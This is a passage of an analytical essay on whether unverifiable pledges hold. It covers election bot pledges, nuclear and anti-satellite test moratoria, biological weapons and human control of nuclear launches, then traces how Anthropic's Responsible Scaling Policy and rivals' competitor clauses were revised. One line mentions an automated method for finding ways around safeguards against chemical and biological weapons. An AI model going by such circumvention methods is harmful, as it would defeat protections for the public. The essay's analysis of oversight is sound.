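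Content is also less useful for identifying bots than for identifying AI images, because most bot posts are text. Romano and colleagues considered it practically impossible to identify AI-written text automatically with full certainty, while many AI images still contained mistakes that a trained reviewer could spot. Even a proven bot does not necessarily break the European code, which covers only bots that "manipulate voter opinions". A party could say that its automated account merely passed on announcements.

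In the repeated game, breaches of a bot pledge have a low chance of detection ($q$) and false alarms are frequent (high $f$), because anyone can run bots in a party's name. Observers can hardly be wrong about who posted an image on a party's official account, but they may still be wrong about whether AI made it.

Parties could narrow the gap by publishing a full list of their accounts and contractors. This would go further than the European code, which asks them to disclose any use of AI in distributing advertisements and to name, preferably on their websites, any organisation that campaigns for them with more than 5 percent of the campaign budget. A bot network can cost far less than that. Investigators would still have to find unlisted accounts, but they would only have to show that a party was behind them, without also proving that the accounts were automated or manipulative.

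Missing labels on AI images will also become harder to prove as image generators improve. Geise and colleagues' coders relied on flaws, such as unrealistic textures in 59 percent of the AI images and visible errors in 37 percent, and fewer images will have them. A ban on making rivals appear to say things they never said should remain easier to enforce. Talarico will always know that he never read his old posts aloud on camera, however realistic the video looks.

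## Detecting a breach: lessons from arms control

Governments have made promises about weapons for much longer than parties have made them about bots, and some of those promises are far easier to check than others. Seismometers on other continents can detect a large nuclear explosion, while a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. If pledges hold because breaches are easy to observe, governments should have kept their promises about explosions much better than their promises about germs. On the whole they did, but they also tended to promise restraint where they had little use for the weapon, which could explain much of this record.

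### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain carried on testing until the end of October, when President Eisenhower's offer of a one-year halt took effect. His pledge was conditional on the Soviet Union holding back too. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in early November, and then all three countries stopped for almost three years.

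When Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse at the end of 1959, he promised to give notice before any new test. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It exploded dozens of devices in about two months, including the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed on September 15.

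The moratorium ended even though everyone could see these explosions. The Soviet government didn't mind being seen, and it evidently accepted the main penalty, which was that the Americans would test as well. But outsiders did not detect the preparations in time. Such a large series of tests must have taken months to organise, which gave the Soviet Union a head start over the Americans, who had to start from scratch.

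It is also debatable whether the Soviet Union broke its word. Khrushchev's condition referred to the Western powers, which included France, and the United States had already declared itself free to test.

Meanwhile, the United States secretly ran experiments that came close to weapons tests. These "hydronuclear" experiments, carried out at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1960 and 1961, released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests. Soviet instruments could not have detected them, so the United States alone decided what its pledge covered.

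### The moratoria since the 1990s

The present moratoria on nuclear testing have lasted far longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would make these national promises legally binding, but it has never entered into force. It has 188 signatories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signing a treaty carries some legal obligation, so the moratoria are a little stronger than a pure pledge of restraint.

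Only three countries have openly tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and none of them had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, runs a monitoring network with 307 of its 337 planned facilities in operation. They record shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material. In a CTBTO statement of February 2026, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network can identify an explosion as consistent with a nuclear test if it is equivalent to at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, which is about a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

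Smaller nuclear tests can go undetected even when the country responsible announces them. Seismologists abroad recorded India's main tests on May 11, 1998, but found no signal from two much smaller ones that India announced two days later. The monitoring network was far less complete then and can now detect smaller explosions.

### Two small tremors in China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, also said that China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless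 and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

DiNanno said that China had used "decoupling", a method that American scientists proposed in 1959. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly in the rock, which carries the shock outwards. In a decoupled test, it explodes inside a large cavity, and far less of the shock reaches distant sensors. The most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In a 2012 report, the US National Academies of Sciences expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. At those factors, a 300-ton test would look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons.

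That is far below the network's general threshold of 500 tonnes. But seismologists may be able to detect explosions of a few tons or less if they can compare them with recordings of earlier explosions at the same site, according to a study that Liang cites. The problem in 2020 was identifying the event. The CTBTO's network recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, but Floyd said the data were not enough to determine the cause with confidence. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal whose pattern could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

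Other evidence has not settled the matter. The think tank CSIS found no signs of a test in satellite images, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. This is only weak evidence that China did not test, because a covert test in a cavity might leave few visible signs. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim when the Polish Institute of International Affairs published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) later that month.

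How much this gap in detection matters depends on what a country could gain from a hidden test. The National Academies report judged that tests below 100 tons would help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its designs and prove that a compact warhead works. A hidden test in the upper range would therefore be valuable, particularly to China, which has conducted only 45 known tests.

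The treaty allows a short-notice inspection of the site to settle such disputes, but only once the treaty is in force. Until then, China would have no agreed way to clear itself if it were honest and would face no inspection if it were not.

### Where the moratoria stood in late 2026

President Trump had already put the American moratorium in doubt. On October 30, 2025, he said he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary didn't clarify what he had ordered.

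Russia also threatened to resume nuclear testing, according to the Associated Press report *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). Each side blames the other, and Moscow blames Washington because the treaty never took effect, as Kommersant reported in *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026). After DiNanno's speech, a senior State Department official said the United States would resume testing to avoid an "intolerable disadvantage", according to *US Accuses China of 2020 Nuclear Test, Vows to Resume Own Testing*.

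Nobody had openly followed through by October 9, 2026, when Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said that no state was openly violating the treaty. The United States had been working on detection. On September 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled test. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Arms control groups had proposed similar measures at test sites in 2005, but some states dismissed the idea as premature.

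For 34 years the United States has kept its pledge not to carry out nuclear test explosions, but it may be about to abandon that pledge because of an event that was possibly an earthquake. Better seismometers won't necessarily solve the problem of false alarms, because as they detect smaller events, they also record more that nobody can explain unless someone is allowed to inspect the site.

### Shooting down satellites

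On April 18, 2022, the United States promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests, in which a missile fired from the Earth destroys a satellite. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites this way five months earlier, creating at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the State Department described the new commitment as "verifiable and attributable by many parties". That seems right, since radars in several countries would detect the debris and the launch site would show who was responsible.

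Canada joined in May, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). In December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. The Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) lists 38 countries that have made the pledge.

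Its coverage is much poorer than that number suggests. Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite in such a test, and of those only the United States has signed. China and Russia voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained.

No destructive anti-satellite test seems to have followed Russia's in November 2021. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which covers information up to the end of February, mentions none among its main developments and found that countries at war were using only non-destructive methods against satellites. But this is weak evidence that the pledge works, because Russia, China and India have held back without signing it. Such tests are also rare. There were four in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, and if they occurred at random at that rate, about a quarter of five-year periods would have none.

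The United States also gave up very little. Its last destructive test was in 2008, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) says the pledge "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008". A satellite follows a predictable path, so it is generally an easier target than a missile. FAS's *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a country can therefore practise on missiles instead, and that the United States would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites. Debris from a destructive test also endangers the testing country's own satellites, and the United States depends heavily on its satellites.

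The pledge also does not stop the United States from developing these weapons or using them in a war, as the Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue* points out in urging the White House to keep it. It does not cover weapons based in orbit either, such as the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project.

Russia's 2004 pledge not to be the first to place weapons in outer space is much harder to check. Since then, 37 countries have made the same promise. The Secure World Foundation reports evidence that Russia may have tested weapons in orbit in 2017, 2019 and 2021. It cannot be certain, because a satellite that approaches another could be inspecting it, repairing it or preparing to attack it. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris, which could also disable a rival's satellite. Roughly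 as many countries have made this promise as the anti-satellite one, but people can argue for years about whether Russia has broken it.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and limited American research to defence. A few months later he extended the pledge to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Almost the only known breach was a small one that a Senate investigation revealed in 1975. CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom despite the president's order.

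Nixon's pledge to give up biological weapons was unilateral and nearly impossible for outsiders to check, yet the United States largely kept it, probably because it did not much want the weapons. They act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also relatively cheap, so their wider acceptance would mainly have helped poorer countries threaten richer ones.

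In 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused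 the outbreak. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The Soviet Union hid one of the largest breaches of any arms agreement for well over a decade, even after an accident that killed dozens of people. The breach would probably have stayed hidden longer without a defector.

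The United States also found it hard to convince others that it was keeping its word, because compliance was hard to observe. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own.

### Tactical nuclear weapons

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces around the world and from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. Within a few years, the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service, far faster than negotiated cuts usually happen.

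Neither the United States nor Russia could inspect what the other did. Each could see some results, such as an empty base, but could not count the other's stored warheads or confirm their destruction. The United States appears to have carried out its main promises. American officials have accused Russia of failing to fulfill all of its own, particularly those covering its ground forces, and outside estimates of Russia's remaining stock vary widely.

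The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 were reciprocal American and Soviet pledges to cut back tactical nuclear weapons. They had no monitoring, and they mostly worked, at least at first. But both governments badly wanted to do what they promised. A failed coup in Moscow that August had shown that the Soviet Union might fall apart, and its warheads were spread across republics that soon became independent. American nuclear artillery in Germany had lost its purpose once the Soviet army began to leave Eastern Europe. The situation was close to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Bush also left himself some room by saying that ships would not carry tactical nuclear weapons "under normal circumstances".

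The timing also fits a later book by the political scientist Vaynman, which links arms control to uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics. She argues that when such uncertainty arises, states that used to rely on informal understandings make agreements with light monitoring, while states that expected deception risk agreements with intensive inspections.

### Why states don't simply allow inspections

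States could usually prove their honesty by letting the other side inspect them, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who can spot a violation will often learn other things too. Inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles, for example, also find out how to attack the base. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing illegal to hide.

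Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and let $q$ be the chance that the other side detects an attempt, as in the earlier model. $V$ is what the two sides save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war, $G$ is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if caught without it, $c$ is the cost of the attempt, and $d$ is the discount factor. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

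$$d\,[a + q(1-a)]\,V \ge d\,a\,G - c.$$

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose. The deal ends if the attempt to build the weapon succeeds, because everyone then sees it, or if the attempt fails but the other side detects it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With $d=0.9$, $a=0.2$, $V=1$ and $c=0.09$, a weapon worth $G=2$ requires a detection rate of only one in eight, but a weapon worth $G=5$ requires seven in eight. A few hidden weapons would matter much more under a total ban than under a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, so Coe and Vaynman expect the limit to need less monitoring.

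If spies and satellites can't reach the required detection rate, the state has to open up to inspections. But if inspections reveal too much, the other side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Suppose a deal needs a detection rate of 50 percent. A deal is possible if the state can safely allow inspections that raise the rate to 60 percent, but not if it can safely go only to 40 percent, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

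In the model, if this security problem did not exist, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring good enough.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several periods:

- Between the world wars, the most successful agreement limited the construction of large warships, which foreign spies could count. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required, because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses.
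- Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. SALT I became possible once the superpowers thought they could do this well enough.
- Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. It therefore never convinced the world that it had stopped, which contributed to the 2003 war.

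The same reasoning helps to explain why states kept only the letter of some agreements. Satellites could count the launchers that SALT I froze, but improvements to the missiles were harder to see. Japan built the cruiser *Atago* larger than it said, which was easier to hide than an extra ship. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them. It left out underground tests, largely because the superpowers could not agree on inspections.

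In Coe and Vaynman's terms, all the pledges in the cases above were deals without inspections, or at least without any in force. Their theory predicts that such promises hold only where outsiders can already see enough to deter cheating. This fits the Soviet germ programme very well. It fits the dispute over Lop Nur less well, because the model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. A state worried about false accusations has more reason to want inspections and to distrust a rival that relies on secret intelligence.

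### Did states only give up what they didn't need?

A sceptic could explain most of this record without mentioning observability. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". It draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book is subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. On this view, states keep promises that require little sacrifice and break the others, and monitoring makes little difference.

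The table sets the two explanations side by side. The judgements about what each country wanted are interpretations.

| Pledge | Could outsiders see a breach? | Did the country still want what it gave up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, except tiny experiments | Yes | The Soviet Union resumed openly, then the United States |
| American test moratorium since 1992 | Yes, above a few hundred tonnes | Not much | Kept, but now in doubt |
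| Chinese test moratorium since 1996 | Yes, above a few hundred tonnes | Probably | No large test, one disputed event |
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Yes | Hardly | Kept so far |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Rarely | Hardly | Kept, apart from the CIA's toxins |
| Soviet promise on biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely | Yes | Broken in secret on a huge scale |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Partly | Mostly not | Largely carried out, with doubts about Russia |

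Countries' goals predict these results better than how easily others could check compliance. The United States kept a promise on biological weapons that nobody could check, while the Soviet Union abandoned a test moratorium even though everyone could see whether it was complying.

The sceptics' explanation also works fairly well for American nuclear testing. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, so it has more data than anyone else. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) said that if it resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. The moratorium thus protects an American lead. Governments have often pursued arms control for advantage as well as for stability or disarmament, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues.

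China is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. It stopped after 45 known tests, has been expanding its arsenal, and would probably learn a lot from more tests. Yet in 30 years it has not carried out one large enough for the network to identify. Either China has kept an inconvenient promise or, if the American accusation is true, it broke that promise only with an explosion small enough that it could hope to escape detection, and went to some trouble to hide it. Either way, the prospect of detection seems to have influenced China, although it may also have wanted to avoid giving the United States a reason to test.

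How easily a breach can be detected also affects how a pledge ends. In 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and in 2025 Trump announced his intention to test, partly because neither could have tested on a large scale in secret. The announcements at least warned the other side. The Soviet germ weapons programme was secret, so the United States had no such warning and kept to an agreement that the Soviets had never really followed.

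Seven cases can't show how much each factor matters, especially because the two are related. States are more willing to make promises that nobody can check when they don't care about the weapon. But the cases suggest that observability matters little when a government has no wish to cheat or wants something so badly that it will break its word in public, and that it matters most between these extremes.

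### What outsiders can see of military software

Military AI is much more like germ weapons than warships, because breaches are hard to detect. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and nobody would mistake it for a civilian ship. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a forest cleared to grow soy, but not the software in a drone. If two countries promised that a person would approve every strike, a drone that required approval could look identical to one that didn't, and a software update could remove the requirement overnight.

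*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two problems in controlling technologies with both civilian and military uses. If military uses are hard to tell apart from civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is used in many parts of the economy and the armed forces, looking closely exposes more secrets. Arms control is least likely where both are true, and both are largely true of AI. The same kind of model can sort photographs for a company or pick targets for an army, and an inspector with enough access to tell which it is being used for might also be able to copy it.

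Governments could still limit the parts of a military system that outsiders can see, such as the number of armed drones or where they are based. But, as under SALT I, each side would remain free to improve what was inside.

### Human control of nuclear launches

Some nuclear states have nevertheless made a promise about software. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for human control over such decisions. Russia does not seem to have made a comparable public commitment.

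The American policy of 2022 requires human involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision, while the statement with China refers only to the decision itself. Under the narrower wording, AI could detect an apparent attack, judge how certain it was and recommend a response, as long as a person then approved it. That person might have only a few minutes and no independent way to check the warning.

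Nobody outside these governments can currently verify the promise in either form. The Soviet Union hid such an arrangement for years. In the 1980s it deployed Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to its missiles if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. Officers in a bunker apparently had to take the last step. The outside world learned about the system only in the early 1990s.

Inspections would face the most severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem. To confirm that a person must approve a launch, an inspector would need to understand how the order travels from the leader to the missile. An enemy with that knowledge could try to cut the connection in a first strike. Even an inspector who read every line of the software could not be sure the same version would be running the next day.

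Weaker checks might be possible. Each country could publish its rules on who must approve a launch, or let foreign officers watch an exercise. It could also demonstrate a physical safeguard, such as a hand-operated switch that no computer can bypass. These measures would make an accidental drift towards automation less likely and give officers a clear standard for reporting violations. But they could not rule out a second, hidden system like Perimeter.

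For now, the pledge probably doesn't depend on verification. Few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so the pledge mostly commits them to what they would do anyway. That could change if faster missiles left less time to decide, or if one government came to believe that a rival had automated its own response. That government would then have a reason to break the pledge and no way to check whether its belief was true.

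## Promises to pause or hold back AI models when rivals do not

AI companies, like governments, worry that holding back will only help a less careful rival. Anthropic still promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training and releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, apparently without ever having had to pause.

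### How the 2023 promise worked

Anthropic pledged to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models could do.

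Regular tests were supposed to show when a model was nearing a threshold. Anthropic had to run them about every three months, or sooner if the effective computing power behind its models (a measure that also counts better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests also had to leave enough margin that a model that passed could grow sixfold before it became dangerous. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause until they were.

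Anthropic (2026) later said that it wanted the policy to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model, and that it hoped rivals would copy the policy. Many did, at least on paper. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI count 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

Williams and Freund also describe an escape clause that many readers seem to have missed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic then lowered its own safeguards, it had to put serious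 effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

### Easier rules before the first real test

Anthropic changed several other rules before 2026. After the first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged, plausibly, that these lapses posed minimal risk, but it responded partly by relaxing the rules. The new version allowed six months between tests and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic argued that rushed tests are worse, which may well be true, but an informal estimate is also much harder to fail than a fixed margin.

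In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at this level came mainly from misuse by many users, not from theft by a few employees.

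Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. The argument about insiders may be correct, but Anthropic had promised to meet a standard or stop, and it made that standard easier just before having to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have passed under the old wording.

The main promise remained in the policy through all these changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

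### Whether the duty ever delayed a model

There doesn't seem to be a public case of the duty to pause delaying a model. The closest case was Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company later said it had managed alone and "at reasonable costs". It applied them as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold.

The policy probably still changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic credits it with speeding up work on classifiers, which scan users' requests and the model's answers to block dangerous material. These classifiers have some commercial cost. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that biologists joke about how strict the company's safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. The policy's demand for safeguards therefore did constrain Anthropic, although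 its promise to pause remained untested.

The next test, the policy's threshold for models that could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, might have been harder. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy without that threshold.

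A company's pledge to pause if it finds a danger gives it a reason not to find one. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a justification for rewriting its pledge. This incentive is a serious problem with any pledge where the signatory decides whether the condition has been met.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

| Subject | Before February 24, 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
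| Safeguards not ready | Pause training and release | No general duty to pause |
| Protection of model weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own promise for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, with reports and safety goals but no such case |
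| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months |
| Plans for future safeguards | Binding but mostly undefined | A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of detailed, non-binding goals |

Anthropic gave several reasons, the main one being a collective action problem. If it paused while others kept developing models with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had become less interested in regulation. Some of the security that later levels might require was beyond any single company, and the research institute RAND had described its own highest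 security standard as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, given how loosely companies had worded the election deepfake accord.

The collective action problem is real, as Williams and Freund agree. But Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of AI development, and any company could say the same about itself. Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

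The new Roadmap has worked better than its non-binding status might suggest. One goal was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an automated method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic says it finished on October 6, 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but a dated goal is easier to check than a duty that depends on a disputed threshold. None of the Roadmap's goals requires Anthropic to withhold a model.

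### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. Two of the appendix's three promises concern "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In AI research, a dramatic speedup means making two years of progress in one year.

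- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
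- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix leaves out the situation that most worried Anthropic, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because the second promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. The standard of evidence also favours going ahead. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

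Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies when AI research counts as automated. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to double, or for Anthropic to expect it to, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. This version keeps the appendix on competitors, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

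Anthropic decided in November that it had reached this threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a company filing of November 10 based the decision on what Anthropic expected from future models. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, though the company called that assessment uncertain.

Under the February wording, even this probably doesn't require a delay. In the same month, Amodei wrote that American companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon catch up. It would also struggle to show that every competitor had strong safeguards. The appendix could therefore easily go unused at the capability level Anthropic wrote it for.

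### Broken promise or permitted amendment?

Anthropic was entitled to change the policy. It had always called the policy a living document, and its board could approve changes after consulting the Trust. It published the new text with its reasons and didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

The escape clause is a weaker defence. It applied only if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Instead of using the clause, Anthropic removed the promise that the clause qualified, along with its duty to lobby for regulation if it ever lowered its safeguards.

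Critics who call this a broken promise have a good point about its purpose. A company promises in advance to pause so that it can't back out when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic changed its promise because it expected that to happen. Williams and Freund say that many people had understood the promise as binding and Anthropic failed to correct them. Some people now trust its other commitments less.

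Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the update more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. This is reasonable but incomplete, because Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let an independent body decide when the escape clause applied. It could at least have given notice of the change, as Eisenhower promised to do before any new nuclear test, but the new policy took effect on the day Anthropic published it.

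Anthropic amended its policy in February rather than breaching it. That is a fairly weak defence, because a company that can withdraw a promise at any time has to keep it only for as long as it wants to.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic has since done what the old promise ruled out. The old policy required Anthropic to secure any model that doubled the pace of AI progress against state-backed thieves, and to pause if it could not. Anthropic now says it has reached a similar threshold, though it bases this on models it hasn't built yet.

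Outsiders have little chance of settling whether a developer's models have crossed a warning threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR had seen a great deal of private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

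### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, its two main rivals had tied some of their safeguards to what others did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind presented the protections in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

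| Policy | When the company may do less | What it must do first or in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Nothing specific, but the trigger is very narrow |
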